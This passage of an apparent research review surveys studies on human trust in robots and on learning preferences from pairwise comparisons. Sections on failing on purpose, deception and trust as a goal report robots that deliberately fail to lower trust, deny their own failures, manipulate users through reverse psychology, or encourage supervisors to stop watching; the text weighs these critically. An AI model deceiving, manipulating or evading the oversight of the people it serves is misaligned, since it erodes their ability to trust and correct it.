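Finally, trust may depend on the task. Participants may have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting and still know the fire exits. Wagner and colleagues see the fact that most people recognised the mistake as evidence against this explanation, but people can notice a mistake and still consider it irrelevant. The explanation also fits Soh and colleagues' finding that trust carries over less readily between different kinds of task. It also fits the fact that errors during the emergency were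 the only thing the researchers found that made people stop following the robot, although a dark, blocked room would put people off for other reasons too.

The best evidence for telling these explanations apart comes from a virtual version of the office. As in the mock fire, a robot guided people to a meeting room, directly or by a roundabout route, and then offered to lead them out of an emergency. This time, people who had taken the roundabout route were much less likely to follow the robot and reported much less trust. So people can treat bad guidance to a meeting as a warning about the robot's guidance in a fire. People sitting at a computer also know they are in no danger, so a sense of safety is not enough to make people follow a faulty robot.

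Something about the physical experiment must therefore have caused the difference, unless it came from who took part. Participants in the virtual experiment were 32 years old on average, rather than mostly students. The real smoke, the robot standing in the doorway or the wish to be polite to a researcher may have mattered, but the data can't separate these effects. Comparing labelled and unlabelled robots in the same building would at least test how much the robot's official role matters. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists other influences that researchers had not yet tested, including people's existing attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and how human the robot looks.

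In a later experiment, described in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it. This supports the earlier finding that people readily follow guide robots in an alarm, although they were already taking part in a robot experiment when the alarm went off.

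### What else changes trust

Hancock and colleagues (2011), however, pooled the results of earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and found that trust was more strongly related to the robot's performance than to the characteristics of the user or the surroundings. But a count of successes and failures leaves out when the failures happened, what kind they were and how the robot responded.

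In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai and colleagues (2013) collected trust ratings while people worked with a robot. They found that failures early in a run lowered trust, but a questionnaire at the end of the run did not show this loss.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested whether the kind of failure matters. Their 54 participants each solved six puzzles with a robot arm, which failed on the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. Some participants saw the same failure all three times, while others saw one of each.

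Trust fell less when the same failure kept happening than when the failures varied. Perhaps people can learn to expect and work around a weak gripper, whereas three different faults suggest that the whole machine is unreliable. The Beta model, which treats all failures alike, would predict the same trust in both groups. A robot could estimate trust better by tracking each kind of failure separately, but it would need more data from each user.

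The arm also responded to its failures in different ways. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. Sometimes it said exactly what had gone wrong, apologised and, if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, corrected the mistake. People rated the arm higher when it acknowledged a failure, even vaguely. Because the most specific explanations often came with a correction, it is hard to tell how much the explanation itself helped.

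A robot's manner can also raise trust without making the robot more useful. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration*, people worked through a mystery with a small talking robot. One version only answered questions and made brief check-ins, while the other offered encouragement and suggestions when people seemed stuck or frustrated. People trusted the encouraging version more, but there was no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. This difference in trust shrank when the robot and the person had trouble understanding each other. The study was small, and because some people dropped out, assignment to the two versions was not fully random. If the result holds up, a friendly robot that estimates trust from its success rate will underestimate how much people trust it.

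### Repairing trust

*Trust repair* means trying to restore trust after a failure, usually by apologising, explaining what went wrong or promising to do better. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested this with 319 people in the virtual office. After taking a roundabout route to the meeting room, the robot apologised for taking so long, promised to be a better guide next time, or gave people a new reason to follow it, such as "This exit is closer." In some apologies, the robot also blamed a faulty camera or a wrong map and said the problem had been fixed.

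All three approaches could work if the message came during the emergency, when the robot was asking people to trust it again. None worked immediately after the mistake. Wagner's slides give figures for one comparison of timing: 23 per cent of people trusted the robot when the message came early, and 70 per cent when it came late. Forgetting explains part of this gap at most. When the researchers shortened the survey that people filled in between the mistake and the emergency, the figures were 33 and 58 per cent. (The percentages suggest groups of only about 30 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.)

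Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one experiment in which a promise to improve restored more trust than an explanation did. In another, a robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than it did when the robot had said nothing. They also cite evidence that robots regain more trust by correcting a mistake on their own than by waiting for permission.

These techniques can all work even if the robot has not become more reliable. For example, the message "This exit is closer" may persuade people even if it is false. Repairing trust improves calibration if the robot has fixed its map, but otherwise it produces overtrust.

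### Aiming for enough trust

Webb and Hunt (2026) propose in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that robots should aim for sufficient trust instead of always trying to raise it. They call this *trust satisficing*, because to satisfice is to settle for what is good enough. How much trust is enough depends on the situation. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building alone, but not enough to let it decide whether to keep searching or help a civilian get out.

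Under their proposal, a robot would estimate its teammates' trust throughout a mission and compare it with the level the current task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build or repair it, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust in the robot. If the robot is becoming poorly suited to the task, it should lower people's trust. In a fire, for example, a guide robot that had lost its way could hand control to a remote operator.

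So far, this approach is supported mainly by argument, although there is evidence for some of its parts. The repair experiments show that a robot can raise trust, at least in a virtual office. Webb and Hunt have studied whether trust could be measured during a mission by how people and robots synchronise their movements. But such estimates would be hard to use, because people's reliance on the robot in the mock fire did not reflect what they had seen it do.

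Lowering trust may be even harder. Robinette has said that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them, and a robot could also try to lower trust by deliberately failing at something harmless. But in the mock fire, an experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down, and this did not stop people from following it.

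## Planning around trust while clearing a table

In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a planner that uses an estimate of a person's trust to choose the order in which a robot arm clears a table. They call it the *trust-POMDP* because trust is the hidden part of the state.

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step, the arm reaches for one of the remaining objects, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves. The team gains or loses points depending on the outcome, and participants knew the point values in advance.

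| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the arm try the glass gains 3 points if it succeeds and loses 9 if it fails. Stepping in scores 0, so if p is the probability of success, letting the arm try is better only when 3p − 9(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.75. For the can, the threshold is 0.67. Dropping a bottle has no penalty, so even someone who expects the arm to drop it loses no points by letting it try. If the arm moves the bottles first, a person who doubts it can watch it succeed several times before deciding about the glass.

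### How trust changes and how it affects choices

The planner needs a model of how trust changes after each object. Trust runs from 1 to 7, the scale of Muir's questionnaire, and follows a simple rule:

expected next trust = m × current trust + c

The numbers m and c (α and β in the papers) depend on the object and on whether the arm succeeded, the arm failed or the person stepped in. Actual trust follows a bell curve around the expected value, which makes this a *linear-Gaussian* model.

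As a made-up example, suppose m is 0.8 and c is 1.4 when the arm succeeds with the can. Trust of 3 then rises to 3.8 on average, while trust of 6 rises only to 6.2. If m is 0.6 and c is 0.8 when the arm fails, trust of 3 falls to 2.6 on average and trust of 6 falls by more, to 4.4. The planner uses only whole levels of trust, so it takes the height of the bell curve at each level and rescales the heights to add up to 1. With an average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the new level is 4 with probability 0.73, 3 with probability 0.22 and 5 with probability 0.04.

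Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the arm online and answered the questionnaire after every object. The first 76 saw an arm that never failed, and the rest saw one that often did. Trust rose after a success and fell after a failure, and it fell most among people who had trusted the arm highly. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or fell slightly. Stepping in also meant that the team lost the points for that object and the person didn't find out whether the arm would have succeeded.

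The planner also needs to predict when people will step in. It assumes that trust determines how likely the person thinks the arm is to succeed with each object. It then applies the noisy-choice model, with the rationality coefficient fixed at 1 and stepping in worth 0:

P(let the arm try) = 1 / [1 + exp(−v)]

Here v is the average number of points that the person expects from letting the arm try. The formula gives these probabilities for two people with different expectations:

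| Chance of success the person expects | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Suppose that watching the arm move the other objects raises someone's expectation of success with the glass from 50 to 90 per cent. An arm that never fails would then average about 0.14 points from the glass by reaching for it first and about 2.6 by leaving it until last.

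Because a bottle is worth only one point, the formula makes the odd prediction that someone who is certain the arm will succeed will still step in 27 per cent of the time for a bottle, but only 5 per cent of the time for the glass. Fitting the rationality coefficient to data, instead of fixing it in advance, could have corrected this.

To check whether trust improves the predictions, Chen and colleagues fitted another version of the model in which people's expectations never change. They compared the two versions by *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the choices people made, so values closer to 0 are better. The model scored −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it.

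This gain is small. The 2018 paper and the later journal version give the same figures, so the figures probably come from the first 76 people, who made about 380 choices. If so, including trust raised the probability that the model typically gave to a person's actual choice from 66.3 to 66.8 per cent. The version with trust also has at least three extra parameters. A common rule of thumb, the Akaike information criterion, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter, which cancels almost the whole gain. The evidence for planning around trust therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

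### From the two models to a plan

The trust-POMDP's state consists of the objects left on the table and the person's trust. After each step, the robot updates its belief about which of seven levels the person's trust is at, first based on whether the person intervened and then on what happened to the object.

The robot learns more about a person's trust from moving some objects than others. Suppose it thinks the person is equally likely to be the 50 per cent type or the 90 per cent type from the table above. If the person lets it take a bottle, its belief in the more trusting type rises only to 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the can and 0.95 for the glass. Moving bottles is therefore a low-risk way to build trust, but the robot learns little from it about how much the person trusts it.

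A standard solver computes the best object to reach for under every possible belief, looking ahead to the end of the task. In a typical run, the robot moves the three bottles, then the can, then the glass. Chen and colleagues estimate that this solver could handle about nine objects and suggest that larger tasks would need methods that plan only from the current belief.

### What happened with people

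Chen and colleagues compared their robot with a *myopic* one, which assumes that people's willingness to let it act never changes. The myopic robot starts with the most valuable objects, first the glass, then the can, then the bottles. Both robots always succeeded, but participants did not know this in advance. In one experiment, 201 people watched videos online and chose whether to step in. In the other, 20 people worked with a real robot arm and could press a button to stop it. About half the participants in each experiment were assigned to each robot. Participants rated their trust after every step, but neither robot used the ratings.

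| Trust-POMDP compared with myopic robot | Online | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in team score, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

Both gains in score were statistically significant. The measured effect with the real arm was very large, but with ten people in each group, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. The 71 per cent reduction fits a fall from seven interventions to two. Chen and colleagues suggest that the online effect was smaller because some participants weren't paying full attention and they saw only videos. Participants in both experiments received a fixed payment, so a broken glass would have cost them nothing, which makes the experiments a weak test of trust as Lee and See define it.

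Average trust over the course of the task did not differ significantly between the two robots, although people intervened far less often with the trust-POMDP. Trust rose during the task with both robots, but the myopic robot reached for the glass at the start, when trust was lowest, while the trust-POMDP reached for it at the end. The trust-POMDP therefore benefited more from the rise in trust, a difference that average trust ratings alone would not show.

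Chen and colleagues also explain the similar averages by the fact that early successes raise trust more than later ones. Some people let the myopic robot take the glass first, and their trust rose sharply, which made up for the larger number who stopped it. The researchers later fitted separate trust rules for the first two steps and the last three. The planner then moves the can second instead of fourth, because an early success with the can builds more trust. They did not report testing this version on people.

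The experiments show that order matters, but not that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust. A robot with a fixed rule, such as moving the safest objects first, would have produced the same order in the typical run. Estimating trust should help more when people's initial trust varies widely, because the robot could start with riskier objects for someone who already trusts it. Testing this would require a comparison with the fixed rule.

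### Failing on purpose

High trust is harmful when a robot arm is bad at handling glasses. Chen and colleagues computed what their planner would do if the arm dropped the glass 90 per cent of the time. Letting the arm try would lose the team an average of 7.8 points, so it is better for the person to step in. The planner's first solution is to have the arm reach for the glass at the beginning, when trust is lowest and the person is most likely to intervene.

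The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately, and reduced the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, the robot infers that trust is already low and soon goes for the glass. If the person lets it take the can, the robot infers that trust is high. It then deliberately fails with all three bottles before reaching for the glass, to make the person more likely to stop it.

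The can is a good test because people's decisions about it reveal a fair amount about their trust, and this arm can handle it safely. With the lower reward for bottles, failing with three of them loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points less likely to let the arm take the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the reduction would have to be about 38 percentage points.

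In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximises trust. (The final journal version gives −1.33 and −1.67.) The difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation. One reason it is so small is that the trust-maximising robot also handles the glass sensibly. It reaches for the glass first, because people will probably stop it before they can see it fail.

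No one has tried this policy on people. The simulated people follow the fitted model exactly, so the scores show only that the policy works if the model is right. Real people may react differently to a run of failures. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made deliberate errors while helping people with bathing or eating. Younger adults' trust fell when the bathing errors began but returned to its starting level while the errors continued. In the feeding task, their trust fell and stayed low, while older adults' trust did not change significantly. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot unbalanced a pendulum on purpose and its users became more involved in controlling it, which is the closest evidence that a deliberate error can get people to step in.

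### Is this deception?

An arm that pretends it cannot hold a bottle is misleading its user, though this can be defended as a way to correct a more dangerous mistake. Chen and colleagues note that their arm cannot speak, and that warnings may not work anyway. For example, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers may ignore this after the car has driven itself well for thousands of miles.

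But the robot needs this trick only because the planner makes it reach for something at every step, even a glass that it expects to drop. If it could leave the glass for the person, the team would lose no points on it and could still earn points from everything else. A score of 0 is what the team would get if the person cleared the whole table alone, and both simulated policies scored below that.

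The deliberate failures also correct the person's false belief that the arm can be trusted with the glass, but they make the person wrongly wary of letting it handle bottles. The planner can't distinguish these effects because it represents trust as a single number. And since the plan ends when the table is clear, it doesn't account for the possibility that the person will refuse the arm's help with bottles the next day.

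The model also assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, which may stop being true once the robot starts deceiving them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that ordinary users seem open to deception that is guaranteed to help the team, but warns that they may judge a robot that lied far more harshly than one that made an honest mistake. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied displays that vehicles use to signal to people outside. Telling participants that the display might deceive them lowered their trust whether or not it did.

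Even harmless tricks can make people trust a robot less in some ways. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot teased people while handing them things. They enjoyed this and rated the robot as slightly more competent than one that simply handed things over, but less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. The table-clearing model could not represent most of these changes, because it covers only trust in the robot's ability.

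Failing on purpose might be defensible if a robot has no other way to prevent a serious accident, but it is hard to justify for a household arm that could leave the glass alone, flash a light or ask for help.

### Asking for help

Robots that can talk have more honest ways to influence people. In *Planning with verbal communication for human-robot collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found that telling people what to do worked best, and that people continued to trust the robot. Explaining the robot's reasons was riskier because many participants doubted the explanations.

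In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) simulate a robot that collects objects from grocery shelves while a supervisor watches through cameras. The robot can try to pick up each object alone or ask the supervisor to do it with a joystick, and the supervisor can interrupt an attempt. The robot succeeds with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones, which are behind obstacles. The team earns 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupts, and loses 4 if the robot fails.

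The researchers fitted a model with two levels of trust, high and low, to the behaviour of 33 people. With hard objects, supervisors let the robot try 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. Under the resulting plan, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless it estimates the probability of high trust to be above about 0.73.

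That threshold follows almost entirely from the points for the current object. If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object, the attempt is worth an average of 1.25 points (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4). Asking for help is worth 1 point, so an attempt is the better choice only if the supervisor will allow it at least 80 per cent of the time. At a belief of 0.73, the chance that the supervisor allows it is 0.73 × 94 + 0.27 × 43, or about 80 per cent. In this task, the robot benefits from knowing the supervisor's trust, but planning ahead to change it adds little.

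In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. People also trusted the trust-aware robot more afterwards, with an average survey score of 50.7, compared with 44.9 for the other.

Some of the 15-point gap was probably luck, because under the researchers' model the trust-aware robot could not average more than about 79. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from estimating trust. The robot that ignored trust never asked for help because attempting a hard object was worth an estimated 1.02 points and asking was worth 1. The researchers did not test a robot that always asked for help with hard objects, which would have been an almost equally reasonable comparison.

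Their model also gives a reason to doubt starting with bottles. In the model, low trust became high trust with probability 0.64 after a success with a hard object, but never after a success with an easy one. Asking for help with a hard object had the same effect with probability 0.13, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Perhaps easy successes reassure people who are new to a robot, as in the table-clearing task, but do little for people who have already seen it fail.

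### Doing what the person expects

People may also stop a robot when it does something sensible that looks wrong to them. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) study a supervisor whose understanding of the task differs from the robot's, such as someone with an inaccurate map of an office. The robot can take the less efficient route that the supervisor expects, or take the most efficient route and risk being interrupted.

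In this model, supervisors watch less as their trust rises. In one example with four levels of trust, they watch 100, 74, 49 and 24 per cent of the time. If the robot takes the expected route, trust rises by one level. The most efficient route also raises trust if nobody is watching, because the job gets done, but lowers it if the supervisor sees the robot take that route. The best plan is usually to take the expected route at the two lower levels of trust and the most efficient route at the two higher ones.

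Seventy-nine people, mostly students, played a ten-round game that tested this plan. In each round, they could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. This robot did not have to infer trust, because participants filled in Muir's questionnaire after every round. A robot that always took the expected route gained trust fastest, but the total cost of its actions and the participants' watching time averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot. Trust in the last round, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for one that chose between the routes at random and 0.39 for one that always took the lowest-cost route.

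The size of the cost difference depends partly on the researchers' choices, since they set the cost of a single action, such as clearing rubble, as high as 245 units. They also excluded anyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, so the results leave out the people most willing to let it work unobserved.

The plan saves money by encouraging supervisors to stop watching. This is safe only if the robot's model of the task is correct, which Zahedi and Sreedharan assume. If the model might be wrong, they suggest including in the planner's calculations a small chance of failure, with a large penalty, when nobody is watching, so that the planner does not build more trust than the robot deserves.

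### Trust as a goal

A robot that only maximised trust might learn bad habits, such as denying its failures. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared a delivery robot's responses to its own failures and found that denial was the best way to keep high trust from falling.

Maximising performance can also lead to manipulation. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulated a robot advising someone who does the opposite of what it recommends when their trust is low. The robot learned to keep trust low and exploit this response. Adding a reward for high trust stopped the manipulation, though it could reduce performance when trust started low.

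Another approach is to set limits on trust and plan within them. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) planned routes for a self-driving car that had to visit certain junctions in order. Along the way, the driver's trust could not fall below 2 out of 7, and on arrival it had to be at least 6 with a probability of at least 0.5. In a driving simulator with 21 people, the planned routes met all the requirements 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for the shortest routes. But the requirements cover only the car's location and the driver's trust, so a route could meet them even if the car's driving did not justify that trust.

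## Learning preferences by asking which motion a person likes better

Chen and colleagues told the people clearing their table how many points each object was worth. A household robot gets no such list, so it has to find out what its owner wants. One way is to show her two motions and ask which she prefers.

Many people find it hard to demonstrate the right motion by steering an arm with several joints, or to give a motion a numerical score, as *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out. Demonstrations can also mislead. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people wanted a self-driving car to drive more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively, so a car that copied them would have been too aggressive for them.

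Sadigh and colleagues instead learned people's driving preferences by asking them to compare pairs of trajectories (a trajectory is a motion's full path over time). Their program created new trajectories to ask about and found the right preference weights faster than programs that did not choose their questions or could not create new trajectories.

### From an answer to a belief

The method repeats four steps:

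1. Describe each possible motion by its features, such as its speed and its distance from people.
2. Choose the pair of motions whose comparison should be most informative, and show it to the person.
3. For every candidate set of preference weights, use the noisy-choice model to work out how probable the person's answer would be if those were the true weights.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule.

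After the last question, the robot plans a motion that scores well under the weights that are now most probable. Zhao (2024), in *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, illustrates the belief update with only six candidate reward functions, each with a starting probability of one in six. Real weights can take any value, so working systems draw a large sample of candidates from the robot's belief about the weights.

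An example with two kinds of owner shows why the choice of question matters. One kind gives speed a weight of 0.8 and distance from people a weight of 0.2, and the other does the reverse. The robot assigns them equal probability and sets the rationality coefficient β to 5. It then asks whether the owner prefers a motion with speed 1 and distance 0 or one with speed 0 and distance 1.

The owner who puts speed first scores the fast motion 0.8 and the other 0.2. The chance that she picks the fast one is 1 / [1 + exp(−5 × 0.6)], or 0.95, compared with 0.05 for the other owner. If its owner picks the fast motion, the robot raises its belief that she puts speed first from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.95.

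Suppose the two motions are nearly identical, one with speed 0.55 and distance 0.45, the other with speed 0.45 and distance 0.55. The speed-first owner scores them 0.53 and 0.47, and picks the faster one with probability 0.57. Her answer moves the robot's belief only to 0.57. The robot would need about 60 questions like this, on average, to become as sure as it was after the first question, because many of the answers would contradict each other.

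### Choosing the next question

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by *volume removal*. After each answer, the robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that answer if the candidate were correct, and the total drops below 1. The volume removed is the size of this drop before the robot rescales the probabilities. The robot asks the question with the largest expected drop.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that this rule has a serious flaw. The expected drop is largest when the robot considers every answer equally likely, whether because it doesn't know what the person wants or because the person could hardly tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score. They concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best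 question usually missed these.

They proposed choosing questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. It also equals the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the result of one fair coin toss, and an answer to a question with two options can supply at most one bit. Here is how the two rules rate three questions in the example:

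| | Speed against distance | Nearly identical motions | Identical motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the speed-first answer | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Expected volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0 |

Volume removal scores these questions equally. Information gain scores the first much higher, and that question is also the easiest for either kind of owner to answer. The information gain formula already accounts for how easy a question is to answer, so the robot doesn't need a separate measure of ease.

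Finding the best sequence of questions is too hard to compute in general, so the robot picks one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this shortcut works nearly as well as the best sequence if the robot can ask somewhat more questions.

The researchers tested both rules on 15 people with two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and on 12 people with a real robot arm reaching among obstacles. In each task, people answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule each question came from. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also saw a final motion based on each set of answers, and preferred the one learned through information gain.

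The researchers had participants rank the features by importance before they started, so that they would answer consistently. People who have never thought about how fast a robot arm should move will probably give noisier answers. That should make easy questions even more valuable, but 15 answers may then teach the robot less than they did here.

### Changing the room as well as the motion

If nobody is near the table, every motion keeps the same distance from people, and no comparison can show how much the owner cares about that distance. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the robot invent the surroundings too. For a robot carrying coffee across a table, it moves the objects around. For a delivery robot, it changes which streets have grass, asphalt or concrete.

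In each imagined setting, CRED draws sets of weights from its current belief, keeps a few that differ widely, and plans the best motion for each. Tung and colleagues call this *counterfactual reasoning* because each motion is what the robot would do if that set of weights were correct. CRED then finds the pair of motions with the highest information gain and searches for the setting where that gain is greatest.

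Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus compared CRED with two other methods, answering six questions per task. The first alternative used random motions in random settings, and the second used variations on the motion that currently seemed best. The table gives median results. Accuracy is the correlation between scores calculated with the learned weights and scores calculated with the researchers' intended weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

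| | CRED | Random motions and settings | Variations on the current best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for its lead over random motions in the coffee task, where a few people's results were far from the rest. Tung and colleagues suspect that these people did not follow the instructions.

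The researchers told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, rather than having them teach their own preferences, so that accuracy could be measured against a correct answer. But that answer included details participants had no way of knowing, such as asphalt being exactly two and a half times as bad as grass, so some of the "errors" in the delivery task may be reasonable readings of the instructions. The study also doesn't show how well CRED works with people who are still making up their minds.

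The random method did much better with simulated users than with people. In simulations of the delivery task, it was the only randomised method that CRED did not beat. But its motions did not have to reach the destination, and people found them hard to interpret. Simulated users apply the scoring formula to any motion, however strange, so they are a poor guide to which questions people can answer.

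### Asking about what the person forgot to show

A robot often has some evidence before it asks anything, such as a few demonstrations. People tend to demonstrate some features of a motion carefully and neglect others. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying a mug may concentrate on keeping the mug away from a laptop and forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then infer that she doesn't mind the mug coming close to people, and waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

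In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to prevent this by correcting the belief before the questions begin. Their program keeps what it learned about features that the person demonstrated carefully. For features demonstrated carelessly, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely. If a feature seems irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes that the weight is close to zero. The robot is then most uncertain about the carelessly demonstrated features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them.

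The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it. Twelve people tried the robot with both the corrected belief and this explanation, with each alone, and with neither, answering ten questions in each of two tasks. Both changes significantly improved the reward function the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced workload, but they did not significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, or their ranking of the method.

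These participants, too, were teaching preferences that the researchers had assigned. The researchers also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study tested the questions but not the robot's ability to identify those features. In simulations where the program identified them itself, the corrected belief raised the reward by an average of 13 per cent over the usual method after five questions. When the program wrongly classed a carefully demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

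Explanations also have drawbacks. If people consider only the distance from the person, as the robot asks, the robot can't learn from their answers how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions continued. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

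### Letting people see the robot improve

A robot that asks informative questions can look as if it is learning nothing. Once it has nearly worked out the weights, it can predict that its owner will prefer a very good motion to a poor one, so asking her to compare them would teach it little. It learns more from motions it expects her to like about equally, such as a fast one that passes close to her and a slow one that keeps well away. She may find both mediocre, even though the robot could already produce a fairly fast one that keeps a comfortable distance.

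Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, address this with CMA-ES-IG, which builds on an existing search method called CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws motions at random from around its current best guess and shifts that guess towards the ones people rank highest. The motions improve but often look alike. CMA-ES-IG draws many motions, sorts them into clusters and shows the one at the centre of each cluster, so that people see motions that are improving and easy to tell apart.

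Fourteen people used CMA-ES-IG, plain CMA-ES and pure information gain to teach two robots. One was an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon. The other was a small tabletop robot that used gestures to express happiness, sadness or anger. Participants ranked three motions at a time instead of choosing between two.

People rated how much the robot adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8. CMA-ES-IG scored 5.18, plain CMA-ES 4.69 and information gain 4.48. CMA-ES-IG was significantly easier to use than plain CMA-ES (5.50 against 4.87), but not significantly easier than information gain (5.13). People also ranked the methods from 0 for the worst to 2 for the best, and the average ranks were 1.48 for CMA-ES-IG, 0.89 for plain CMA-ES and 0.63 for information gain.

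Information gain came last with people, although it may have learned their preferences at least as accurately. The study used four features to describe the arm's motions and six for the gestures. In simulations with four and eight features, information gain recovered the true weights better than CMA-ES-IG did, and it fell behind only with 16 or more. Dennler and colleagues could not check accuracy with participants because the correct weights for their preferences were unknown. The result is still a good reason not to judge these methods on accuracy alone, because an owner who sees no progress may stop answering.

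### Grouping people with similar preferences

A robot can also manage with few answers from each person by using answers from others. If most owners belonged to the two types in the earlier example, one well-chosen question would identify a new owner's type correctly 95 per cent of the time.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREC, a method that finds such groups without knowing them in advance. It starts with a rough reward function for each group and assigns each user to the group whose function best explains their answers. It then refits each function, mainly to its own group's answers, and repeats both steps. Other users' answers also count slightly, so that a small group's function does not fit its members' mistakes too closely. Part of the motivation is regulatory, because a company would struggle to validate a separate controller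 for every wearer of a medical exoskeleton but could validate three or five.

PREC has not yet been tested with people. Kim and colleagues tested it on 30 scripted users, who labelled short clips of simulated walking and running robots as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Each user gave 50 labels for the grouping test. The researchers used a silhouette score to measure how well the groups matched the users' true weights. The score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62, but with five groups the scores were 0.54 and 0.27.

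The researchers then trained one controller for each group. With three or five groups, users were better off on average than when they all shared one controller or each had their own. The worst-off 30 per cent also did better. Training a shared controller means compromising between conflicting preferences, and a single user provides too few labels to train a personal one. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

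The scripted users judged motions on only three features and made the kinds of errors that the researchers had programmed. The test therefore shows that PREC can find groups, but not that people's preferences fall into a few groups. Someone with unusual tastes would get a controller designed for other people. With enough answers from each person, a separate controller for each should do better, since no group's weights fit every member exactly.

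### When the features leave something out

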